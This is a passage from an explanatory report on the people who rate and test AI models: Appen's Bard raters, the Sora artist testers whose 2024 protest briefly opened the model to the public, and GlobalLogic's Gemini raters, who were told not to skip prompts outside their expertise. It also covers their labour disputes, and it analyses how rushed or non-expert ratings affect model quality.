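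The raters therefore got their jobs back without a public ruling on whether Appen had broken the law or whether Google was also their employer. In September 2023, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2023), an NLRB regional director ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group, its Content Creation Operations team. Those workers worked for Accenture, another Google supplier, and the decision did not cover Appen's raters.

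### What Congress did with the warning

Stackhouse mentioned no reply from the two senators in his September statement. But that month he travelled to Washington for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a meeting of senators, technology executives and labour leaders. CWA reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, presented his account there.

On 13 September, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of lawmakers in writing to Google and eight other AI companies about the treatment of data workers. The announcement from Jayapal's office, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023), is mostly about exploitation, but the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2023), also links working conditions to quality, as Stackhouse had. The lawmakers wrote that companies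 expected workers to screen out dangerous chatbot answers but might give them little time to do it. The letter contained questions for the companies and did not require Google to change any deadline.

### What Google's instructions asked for

Alba's July 2023 report drew on interviews with six current Google contract workers and on copies of the raters' instructions, which confirmed that some deadlines were as short as three minutes. The instructions are the best support for Stackhouse's account because they do not depend on the memory of anyone in the dispute.

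Raters had to judge how helpful an answer was, considering qualities such as its specificity, coherence and freshness. They also had to make sure that it did not "contain inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", and could rely on what they already knew or a quick web search to do so. According to the instructions, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

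One example in the instructions was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The instructions classed this as a minor error in that context. Another example dealt with evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosage of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where a wrong number could harm someone.

These instructions weaken part of Stackhouse's case, because he thought a proper check would take ten minutes and Google had not asked for one on some tasks. A rater who only has to decide which of two answers is clearer may not need that long. But Google also wanted raters to keep out misleading information, and its examples included medical evidence. Although a quick search may be enough to check the date of a film, it is a poor way for someone without medical training to check a dose.

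### Google's reply

Google told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating for tone, presentation or other qualities. It said it collected ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were far from its only way of promoting accuracy.

A rater who approves a wrong dose of lisinopril does not directly put that dose into Bard's next answer. Google can combine many people's scores, which may cancel out some mistakes, and it can test the model in other ways. Having separate people judge tone and accuracy also makes sense, though the raters would need to know which they were judging.

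Google's reply does not rule out an indirect effect. Google said that it used the feedback to improve its models, so the ratings must affect what those models produce at some point. If raters hurriedly approved plausible errors, training on their ratings could teach Bard to produce more of them, and using the ratings to compare two versions could make the less accurate one look better. Both are indirect versions of what Stackhouse warned about. According to Search Engine Land, Google had long said that ratings did not directly change search rankings either, but that it could use them to evaluate changes to the search engine.

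Google also did not say how many tasks were meant to test accuracy, how it set the deadlines or how often hurried raters were wrong. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much damage the deadlines did. Stackhouse showed that raters worked under conditions likely to produce bad judgements, but nobody has publicly traced a particular false answer from Bard to a rushed rating. Outsiders would struggle to do so without Google's records.

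Google raters still faced short deadlines after Bard. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article about a later rater whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and she too began to doubt the quality of her work. Her limit was still far longer than two or three minutes, but her tasks may also have been longer.

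### The end of the Appen contract

On 20 January 2024, eight months after the letter, Google told Appen it was ending their contract. All Appen's work for Google would stop by 19 March, including the jobs the six raters had won back. According to Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024), Google gave a "strategic review process" as the reason. Appen said it had not known about the decision beforehand and called the news "unexpected and disappointing".

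Google had accounted for $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, about 30 per cent. In February, Appen announced a further $13.5 million in annual savings and said it would eventually close its offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle.

A Google spokesperson told The Verge that the company was adjusting many of its supplier partnerships to make its operations "as efficient as possible". Google seems to have still needed raters. Search Engine Journal noted in *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024) that new listings for search raters had appeared by 26 January. The listings would fit a change of supplier, but they don't explain why Google wanted one.

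The Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google's decision to end the contract would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. In *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), it accused Alphabet of eliminating the jobs without severance pay, transparency or accountability. The union noted that the raters had been organising for years, but it did not claim that Google had ended the contract because of that or because of Stackhouse's letter. A week later, it filed another charge against Google and Appen as joint employers. The NLRB's docket, *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), lists the allegation only as "Coercive Rules", which concerns restrictions on workers, not the loss of the contract.

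## The artists who opened Sora to the public, 2024

Unlike Stackhouse, who also warned about Bard, the artists who tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained almost entirely about their working conditions. On 26 November 2024 a group of them put up a web page that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model, along with an open letter accusing OpenAI of using them as unpaid testers and publicists. The page worked for about three hours before OpenAI suspended access for all the artists in the programme, including those who had not taken part in the protest.

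### What the artists were invited to do

Sora turns a written description into a short video. When OpenAI announced it in February 2024, it gave access to outside red-teamers to test it for harmful uses and to artists to test it for beneficial ones, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. OpenAI wanted the artists, designers and filmmakers to tell it how to make the model more helpful to creative professionals. Others seem to have done most of the formal safety testing. OpenAI's *Sora system card* describes external red-teamers in nine countries who tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024.

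The artists' programme, known as the alpha, gave its roughly 300 members free access to Sora but no wages. Manuel Sainsily and Will Selviz, who make films and installations in Canada, joined in February. In *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025), a recorded OpenAI Forum talk, they recalled testing the model's limits and its user interface. They also generated roughly 900 to 1,000 clips for one short film.

Jake Elwes, a British artist who had worked with AI for nearly a decade, joined much later. In an essay about the protest, Elwes describes an October 2024 invitation with the option to enter a film in a competition. OpenAI would use the winning films to showcase Sora.

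The artists had few formal duties. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had to use Sora "responsibly" and not share confidential details while it was in development. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked* reports that the company did not explain what counted as responsible or confidential. At least one artist, the musician André Allen Anjos, who performs as RAC, was under a non-disclosure agreement. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024) reports that he cited the agreement when he spoke to the press.

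### Three hours on Hugging Face

The group built its page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and demonstrations, under the username PR-Puppets. When a visitor typed a description, the page sent it to OpenAI's servers with an authentication token (similar to a password) from the early-access programme. The servers returned a clip of up to ten seconds. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it connected directly to OpenAI's interface for Sora and probably ran a faster "turbo" version, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

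The group had therefore given away access to Sora, not the model itself. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that losing the code and weights would have been far more damaging. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. To end the access the group had shared, OpenAI only had to stop accepting the testers' credentials.

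Users of the social network X urged one another to try the page before it disappeared, and a long queue formed. The page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a website about the protest (Elwes, 2024). Some users saved dozens of the clips with their prompts and reposted them elsewhere.

OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reported that the company would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine.

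### What the letter was about

*DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, the letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, is mainly about pay and the freedom to criticise. It does not claim that Sora was dangerous, or mention faked footage of real people or biased results. It comes closest in an objection to "how the tool is shaping up ahead of a possible public release", which it does not explain. Elwes later complained that the programme was "safety taped", meaning too restricted, whereas Labenz had worried about too few restrictions when he tested GPT-4.

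The artists' first complaint was that hundreds of people were providing unpaid bug testing, feedback and experimental work for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool".

That did not answer the artists' objection, which was that OpenAI got useful work for nothing, not that it had forced them to work. OpenAI supported their claim that the work was useful when it said that hundreds of artists had "shaped Sora's development, helping prioritize new features and safeguards", though it did not say which safeguards. OpenAI did sometimes pay outside testers, including most of the GPT-4 red-teamers whom Murgia interviewed.

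Free access to Sora also had value. An alpha artist who defended the programme in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) said Sora cost $200 a month after its release, as part of a ChatGPT Pro subscription, so two months of early access was worth about $400. The artist also valued the head start over other professionals and the chance to travel at OpenAI's expense. Whether this was a good bargain might depend on how much time an artist spent reporting faults rather than making films, and it is unclear how many hours the artists gave to feedback.

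The artists also complained that OpenAI would screen films by only a few of them, chosen through a competition, and that this was "minimal compensation" compared with the publicity OpenAI would gain. This complaint, too, is mostly about pay. The Domus artist, who entered the competition, agreed that the prizes of around $1,500 were low but stressed that nobody had to take part. Sainsily said that he and Selviz were among 12 artists, about one in 25 of the programme's members, selected for the New York stop of Sora Selects, OpenAI's screening tour. The complaint that few would benefit was therefore fair, although many artists may have joined without expecting a screening.

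The artists used "art washing" to mean that OpenAI was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. There is clear evidence that OpenAI used testers for publicity. Its March 2024 post *Sora* presented work by seven artists and studios, all of whom praised the model. One was OpenAI's artist in residence. Paul Trillo, a director, said working with Sora was the first time he had "felt unchained as a filmmaker".

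The post does not show that OpenAI pressed anyone for praise, and the artists in it may have been sincere. The Domus artist reported no duty to promote the company, and would not have joined if there had been one. Elwes thought the pressure was subtler, because OpenAI presented unpaid participation as an honour. Publishing favourable comments is ordinary marketing, but it becomes misleading if testers who dislike the product cannot respond in public. The charge of art washing therefore depends largely on the letter's remaining complaint.

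### Whether OpenAI controlled what testers could show

The artists wrote that "every output needs to be approved by the OpenAI team before sharing". This rule could let OpenAI block the best evidence against its own product, because critics of a video generator need videos to make their case. For example, if an artist asked Sora for ten clips of a chief executive and got ten white men, a written description of the result would be easier to dismiss than the clips themselves.

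Wired's journalists found racist, sexist and ableist bias in Sora after its release, according to anlen and Cizek in *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*. An alpha artist who noticed similar bias in the autumn of 2024 would have needed OpenAI's approval to show it, if the letter described the rule correctly.

The Domus artist, however, wrote that testers were free to publish what they made as long as they respected intellectual property. Both accounts could be honest. If OpenAI checked each video for copyrighted characters and approved nearly all of them, one artist might see this as freedom and another as censorship. The terms may also have changed during the year, or differed between artists. OpenAI did not address the point in its statements to the press, and the letter gave no example of a video the company had refused.

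It is therefore unclear how strict the approval rule was, but testers had other reasons to keep quiet. They had to keep some details confidential, and OpenAI would not tell TechCrunch which ones. A cautious artist might have treated any unflattering fact about Sora as confidential. According to Tech.co, The Washington Post called the protest unusual because companies tightly control feedback from early testers and harsh criticism rarely becomes public. Artnet asked the group whether OpenAI could legally stop them from sharing their videos and whether they feared repercussions, but the group declined to answer.

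### Who was behind the protest

The group listed no names at first, then added some to the page during the day. The Washington Post put the group's size at about 20, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, while Gizmodo counted 16 authors. The version of the letter that remains online lists 17 names, some of them pseudonyms or collectives, and states that other testers signed anonymously.

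Elwes has publicly claimed a leading role in opening the access, and disputes that it was a leak or a hack. The protest's website credits Elwes and "an anonymous hacktivist" with organising the letter, and lists about a dozen others as its editors. People who edited or signed the letter did not necessarily help build the page.

Anyone who agreed with the petition could sign it, though Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) described the signatories as artists. The article counted more than 600 signatures on 27 November, the day after the leak, and Quartz counted more than 630 that morning. That is more than twice the number of testers in the programme, so the count measures public sympathy and is weak evidence of opinion inside the alpha. Twenty protesters would be about 7 per cent of the 300 testers, but others may have agreed with them and kept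 quiet because of their confidentiality terms.

Anjos said the protesters did not speak for most of the artists, who were "excited about being involved". The Domus artist agreed with much of the letter but could not follow its advice to switch to open-source tools, which need powerful hardware and technical skill. The artist also thought it hollow to enjoy free access for months and walk out a few weeks before the release. That criticism is less fair to Elwes, who had joined only in October.

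Most of the people who commented had a stake in the dispute. Sainsily and Selviz praised the alpha in April 2025, but they were speaking at an OpenAI event and were still testing unreleased features for the company. Elwes, on the other side, acknowledged that being able to cut ties with a large technology company was a privilege.

### Was opening the model a good way to protest?

Early on, before the leak, Elwes told OpenAI that any participation would have to be critical, and said that its engineers were pressing ahead without always considering the effect on artists. Elwes does not report OpenAI's reply, or whether anyone in the group had formally objected to the lack of pay or the approval rule. The artists could reach OpenAI's staff, but there is no sign that the company had named an official channel for complaints about the programme itself.

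Technology publications covered the leak within hours, and most quoted the letter at length. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had begun as a company whose research was open to all.

However, much of the attention went to Sora. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* (2024) observed that for many people the main effect was a chance to play with a model they had been reading about since February. One user on X called the results "incredible". The protest gave OpenAI more of the free publicity that the artists had objected to providing.

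The leak also carried some risk to the public. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had recently said the company was holding Sora back partly to get "safety/impersonation/other things right". The page let strangers use Sora before OpenAI had finished that work. The danger was probably small, since visitors made only 217 videos, most of those posted online had OpenAI's visible watermark, and the company could end access at any time. But the group could not have known what people would make or how quickly OpenAI would react.

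OpenAI's suspension of access hurt the other testers more than the protesters. The protesters had decided to give up their own access and any future work with OpenAI, and Elwes's accounts mention no legal action against them. The other artists had not made that choice, and some were in the middle of projects they hoped would advance their careers. OpenAI shares the responsibility because it suspended everyone when it might have blocked only the leaked credentials. Still, a company that doesn't yet know whose credentials are in use will often shut everything off first, and the group could have foreseen that. It is unclear whether the suspension also interrupted the separate red team, whose safety testing was still under way.

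The artists could have published the letter alone. It would have made the same case, because a working copy of Sora is not evidence about pay or publicity, and it would not have exposed the model or given OpenAI a security reason to suspend anyone else. It would also have drawn less coverage. Some signatories were well known, and Elwes had shown work at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, but an open letter about unpaid artists is a much smaller story than a leak of one of the most anticipated products in AI.

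They could also have published the letter with a few of their own unapproved videos. This would have tested the approval rule directly, and any penalty would probably have fallen only on the people who broke it. That seems a better way to raise complaints like these than opening the model to everyone.

### What happened to Sora

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, 13 days after the leak. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported that demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating new accounts. OpenAI's *Sora is here* announced that the company was blocking sexual deepfakes and would at first limit uploads of images of people. Well before the protest, OpenAI had promised to release Sora by the end of the year, so the leak probably did not cause the release.

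OpenAI continued to use artists in its publicity. On release day it published *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024), a profile of an artist who used the model to challenge patriarchal imagery. It also screened artists' films for industry executives in New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo. Anlen and Cizek present the screenings as a response to the criticism, but the letter had already complained about a competition for screenings, so OpenAI must have planned at least some of them before the letter appeared.

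OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the terms for creative testers, whether on pay, approval or confidentiality. After the leak, it said it would continue to support artists through grants, events and other programmes.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app, which had gone viral the previous autumn and alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026). The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The research team moved on to simulating the physical world for robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, the interface through which other companies' software used the model.

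## The Gemini raters told to judge answers outside their expertise, 2024 to 2025

Unlike the Sora artists, who could show the public the product they were complaining about, the raters who worked on Google's Gemini had only their instructions to show. In December 2024, Google had its supplier GlobalLogic tell raters to stop skipping questions they lacked the expertise to judge. At least one rater objected in an internal chat. The news site TechCrunch soon reported on the chat and the new guidelines, though nobody has said publicly who showed them to its reporter.

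Over the following year, raters also told the Guardian that they doubted the quality of their work, while some of their colleagues fought GlobalLogic over pay. One of those colleagues complained to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and lost his job.

### The rule before and after

Under the old guidelines, raters skipped a task if they lacked the "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. For example, a rater with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology.

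The new guidelines reversed this: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists two remaining exceptions. Raters could skip a task if it was missing something essential, such as the whole question or answer, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Neither exception let them skip a task because they lacked the expertise to judge it, such as one about a rare disease they had never heard of.

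The second exception may also have been weaker than it looked. Rachael Sawyer, the GlobalLogic worker who described colleagues learning they had been laid off when their logins failed, told the Guardian that nobody asked her to sign a consent form when she started, although her work included distressing material. She later received one and refused to sign it. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic seems to have let the matter drop, but Sawyer's working conditions stayed the same.

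One contractor responded to the new rule by writing that they had thought "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Previously, raters could skip a question and it could go to someone who might know the answer, but the new rule required them to score it anyway.

The contractor objected in GlobalLogic's internal correspondence, but the rule had come from Google. None of the published accounts mentions a reply from either company, or any way for GlobalLogic's raters to ask Google to reconsider.

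Google may have had sensible reasons for the change. People can underestimate what they know, and a rater who skips every medical question also gives no useful feedback on whether the answers are clear. Specialised questions may have gone unrated because too few raters felt qualified. The note also made ratings under the new rule more informative than those under the system Ed Stackhouse described at Appen, where raters who guessed to avoid a penalty left no sign of it.

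### Google's reply

Google did not answer TechCrunch's questions before the article appeared, but it later sent a statement, which Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes in full. Shira McNamara, a Google spokesperson, said that raters judge style, format and other qualities as well as content. Their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", she said, but "when taken in aggregate" help Google measure how well its systems are working.

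A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were scoring only the parts they understood. A rater with no knowledge of cardiology can still notice that an answer is badly formatted.

This is reasonable if Google keeps the formatting and accuracy scores separate. If it combines them, a well-formatted answer with a dangerous mistake could get a good score from a rater who understood everything except the mistake. Google did not explain how it combined the scores or what it did with the notes.

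The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test Google had released that week. It checks whether a model's answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs", such as a document supplied with the question. A model could do well on this test and still get a drug dose wrong without a document to consult, so the test does not replace a rater who knows the right dose.

Google had said much the same about Bard's raters in 2023, and the same objection applies: ratings can still affect a model indirectly.

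GlobalLogic's raters also edited and rewrote answers, according to HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025). Fraizer writes that Ricardo Levario, the union organiser, often rewrote the model's answers or drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. McNamara's statement was about ratings, so it does not explain what happened to the answers that raters rewrote. If Google trained a model to imitate them, one rater's mistake could affect the model more directly than a bad score would.

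### What averaging can fix

Google was right that combining many ratings can remove some mistakes. This works best when each rater judges independently and is right much more often than not.

Suppose several raters each judge whether a medical answer is safe or dangerous, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority would be right. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of Google's raters.

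| How often each rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

In the first row, all three raters are right 72.9 per cent of the time and exactly two are right another 24.3 per cent. The majority is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time, clearly more often than any one rater.

If non-expert raters are each right 55 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right only about 57 per cent of the time. It would take more than 160 of them to match one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, so adding non-experts is an expensive way to replace an expert.

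In the last row, the majority does worse than a single rater. This could happen with false answers that sound convincing. If most people without medical training would believe a particular mistake, adding more such raters makes the mistake more likely to pass.

Google's argument works better for comparing two versions of a model than for checking a single answer. Suppose the new version gives the better answer to all 1,000 medical questions in a test, and one rater compares the two answers to each question. If raters choose the better answer 55 per cent of the time, the new version will win about 550 comparisons. If the two versions were equally good, each would win about 500, and a result as lopsided as 550 to 450 would rarely happen by chance. Google could then tell which version was better, even though about 450 of the judgements were wrong.

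But Google could not learn from the 550 votes which of the new version's answers might hurt someone. The comparison would also fail if the raters made the same mistakes. If the new version were more fluent but less accurate, non-experts might prefer it, and more votes would make Google more confident in the wrong choice.

### Consensus meetings and the expertise note

The table is based on the assumption that raters judge answers independently. But some raters describe consensus meetings, where those who scored an answer differently talk until they agree.

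Discussion among three raters can improve a score, for example when a former nurse explains to the other two why a dose is wrong. But raters may also defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. If three raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If they always adopt the first speaker's view, that falls to 90 per cent. Google would still receive three matching scores and could mistake them for three separate opinions.

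Recording each rater's score before the meeting would avoid much of this problem. Google could then see how often raters disagreed and who changed their mind. It is unclear whether GlobalLogic kept the original scores.

Raters can also make the same mistake without consulting each other. They see the same model answer, and if they do not know the subject, they may all search for the same terms and rely on the same web page.

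The expertise note could repair some of the damage if someone used it. For example, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time might rate an answer along with two non-experts who are each right 55 per cent of the time. If all three votes count equally, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, less often than the expert alone. If the two non-experts have added notes, Google can leave out their votes on accuracy and keep their opinions on style.

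If all three raters added notes, Google would know that nobody qualified had checked the answer and could send it to someone else. It could also count the notes by subject to see which specialists it needed to hire. For these purposes, the note might be better than the old skip button.

This depends on raters recognising what they do not know and on someone at Google or GlobalLogic reading the notes. Neither company has said publicly that anyone read them.

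### What raters told the Guardian

In September 2025, the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal based on interviews with ten workers. They said that people without specialist training were checking answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. The work they described fitted a rule that TechCrunch had described nine months earlier.

One rater told the Guardian that she had worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that the rater was under pressure to work faster at the time. She imagined someone sitting in a car, having just learned they had the disease, "googling what I'm editing".

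Raters were also losing time they needed to look up what they did not know. ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025), a commentary on the investigation, quotes the passage about a rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. Fifteen minutes is long enough to read 500 words several times, so the shorter limit would have mainly affected her checking. An oncologist might spot a wrong chemotherapy dose immediately, while a non-expert would first have to find a reliable source and understand it. A shorter deadline therefore does more harm when raters cannot skip unfamiliar subjects.

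Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask one another too many questions, although it expected them to be 97 per cent accurate. The company imposed the restriction during the union campaign, and Fraizer describes it as a way to limit organising. It would also have made it harder for moderators to get help from colleagues who knew the answer.

The Guardian also reported on an April 2025 guideline that let the model repeat a slur the user had already written, though not introduce one itself. Google denied that its policy on hate speech had changed. Both accounts could be right if the policy stayed the same but the instructions for scoring answers became more detailed or more lenient. Repeating a slur can also be justified, such as when a user asks for a translation of a threatening message. The guideline is weak evidence that Gemini had become less safe, but raters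 who had learned to mark down every slur might well have seen it as a retreat.

Google told the Guardian that raters provided "external feedback on our products" and that this feedback did not directly affect its algorithms or models. Google's statement did not address whether a rater could reliably judge advice about chemotherapy. According to Tangermann, a GlobalLogic rater told the newspaper that the workers did not know what happened to their work or what purpose it served. If so, they could not check Google's account.

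### Why some raters warn their families

In a later article, the Guardian interviewed AI workers who tell their friends and families to avoid the technology. According to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, some had banned their children from using it. Their reasons included biases that nobody had checked, unclear instructions, too little training and too little time. They also had to assess medical answers they were not qualified to judge.

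These workers have seen the process from the inside and gain nothing obvious from criticising it. But they may see more failures than ordinary users do, because part of their job is to look for them. SlashGear's reporter, who has also worked as a rater, was sometimes asked to make a model break its own rules on offensive content.

The reporter agreed that the deadlines were too short for careful work, but does not tell people to avoid AI, partly because ratings are only one of the ways companies test their models. The reporter never learned which company's model the work was for, so could not have taken a concern to its developer.

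### What the union asked for

The raters' best-organised campaign was about pay and working conditions, not the rule on skipping. In April 2025, GlobalLogic's raters released a letter to two of the company's executives and to Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* calls for standard pay bands, paid leave, holiday pay and clearer information about how long contracts will last.

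The letter connects these demands to product quality. The raters describe themselves as essential to the accuracy and safety of Google's AI, and argue that "When employees suffer, products suffer." They also write that workers were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because those roles brought no extra pay. In the union's survey, 70.2 per cent of respondents who had been promoted had not received a raise.

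If experienced raters would not become reviewers, fewer people may have been available to catch mistakes by colleagues working outside their expertise. This argument does not appear in the letter, and the survey does not measure accuracy. It is unclear whether Kurian or the GlobalLogic executives replied.

The raters may have left the rule on skipping out of their letter because they cared more about pay, or because American labour law gives workers clearer protection when they act together over pay and conditions. A senior Google executive received the letter, but it did not include a request to fix the problem the contractor had raised in December.

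### The rater who complained to Hitachi

Levario had complained through a formal channel two months before the letter, though his complaint also concerned the right to discuss working conditions. He had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade before he joined GlobalLogic in May 2023. He was one of its first 25 "super raters", a better-paid group who usually had master's degrees or doctorates. By 2025, he led tasks for his team.

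On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. About two weeks later, the company introduced a new policy on those channels. Fraizer reports that the policy banned using the channels during working hours. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that, according to the union, the policy banned talk of wages but allowed subjects unrelated to work.

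A manager then discouraged raters from discussing pay and benefits at work and told them they could "share memes" instead. Union members had a recording of the remarks. Levario complained to Hitachi the next day. The following Monday, GlobalLogic answered his complaint, then dismissed him a few hours later.

Levario told Eidelson that GlobalLogic said it dismissed him for violating the new policy. The union alleged that the company had created the policy because he raised questions about pay, and then dismissed him for the same reason. According to Eidelson's report of the charge, the union did not claim that he was dismissed because of the complaint to Hitachi.

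So he may already have been about to lose his job when he wrote to Hitachi. But if the union is right, the company still dismissed him for speaking up. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, also reports that he had complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

The channel was also poorly suited to concerns about Gemini. Hitachi owned the supplier, GlobalLogic, but Google had written the rule on skipping. Even if Hitachi had investigated Levario's complaint independently and ordered GlobalLogic to take him back, it would have had no authority over how Google used the ratings.

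Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, according to Fraizer, but GlobalLogic dismissed two more workers that spring. One was Michael Bailey, a super rater. When his team heard that its workload would increase, he said it would be nice if their laid-off colleagues were still there to help. At a later meeting, managers warned him about trying to "rally the troops". He recorded the meeting with their consent and shared the recording in a private chat for union members. GlobalLogic dismissed Bailey after a team leader got into the chat and saw the recording. The other worker lost her job after warning colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

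### The layoffs of 2025

WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic and other firms had lost their jobs, many of them the previous month. HR Grapevine, summarizing WIRED's article, named Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024. Workers alleged that the layoffs were part of a wider effort to silence protests about pay and conditions.

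Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Alphabet, according to Business Standard. The reply leaves open whether a change in Google's demand led to the cuts.

The evidence of retaliation is weaker for these layoffs than for the dismissals of Levario and Bailey. GlobalLogic had been cutting raters since early in the year, so it may have been shrinking the project for other reasons. The published summaries do not show whether union members were more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs.

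GlobalLogic may also have expected to need fewer people. HR Grapevine reports that WIRED saw documents suggesting the company was building an AI system to rate answers automatically. If such a system learned from the scores of people who did not understand the subject, it might repeat their mistakes. The company could also use the expertise notes to leave out those scores when it trained the system.

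### The labour board in 2026

The union filed three charges with the NLRB. The first, filed on 18 February 2025, concerned retaliation and restrictive rules. The docket for the second, filed on 7 March, lists retaliation and surveillance (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer*, 2025). The mention of surveillance fits Bailey's account of the private chat, although the docket does not name him. The third, filed on 30 May, concerned a dismissal.

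None of the three charges had led to a published decision when the dockets were last available. The first was still open in December 2025, the second in February 2026 and the third in April 2026. If the NLRB finds that GlobalLogic broke the law, it can order the company to change its policies and reinstate workers with back pay, but Eidelson notes that it cannot impose punitive damages.

The charges name GlobalLogic, Hitachi and a company called Digitive as employers, but not Google, which Stackhouse's union had named alongside Appen in 2023. A complete victory at the NLRB would therefore not require Google to change the rule on skipping or do anything else.

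The NLRB had too few members to decide cases for much of 2025, but it was issuing rulings again by spring 2026. On 8 April, a three-member panel ruled that Google and Accenture had to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union as joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts. The panel did not re-examine whether Google was a joint employer, because it held that Google had already had the chance to argue the point. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that the decision allows Google to contest its status in court.

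The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, and a rule change may make a similar claim harder for them. In February 2026, the NLRB formally restored its 2020 joint-employer standard, according to Redmond (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that welcomed the change. Under that standard, a company is a joint employer only if it has substantial, direct and immediate control over the workers' essential conditions of employment. Writing the guidelines for a task might not be enough if another company sets the workers' pay and hours and decides whom to fire.

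### Wrong medical answers and the rule on skipping

The Guardian investigated AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results, and found wrong answers to questions about liver function tests. SlashGear reports that the mistakes could have led people with serious health problems to think they were well. Google removed the overviews for those questions after the investigation.

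GlobalLogic's raters worked on AI Overviews as well as Gemini, according to HR Grapevine. A non-expert could therefore have rated an answer about liver tests and missed the mistake, but nobody has shown that this happened. The rule TechCrunch reported was for people rating Gemini, and it is unclear whether it also applied to work on AI Overviews. It is also unclear whether any rater saw the liver answers before the public did.

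The mistakes could also have come from false information in a model's original training data, or from the model summarising a correct web page inaccurately. Language models were inventing medical facts long before December 2024, so a wrong answer after that date is not evidence that the new rule caused it.

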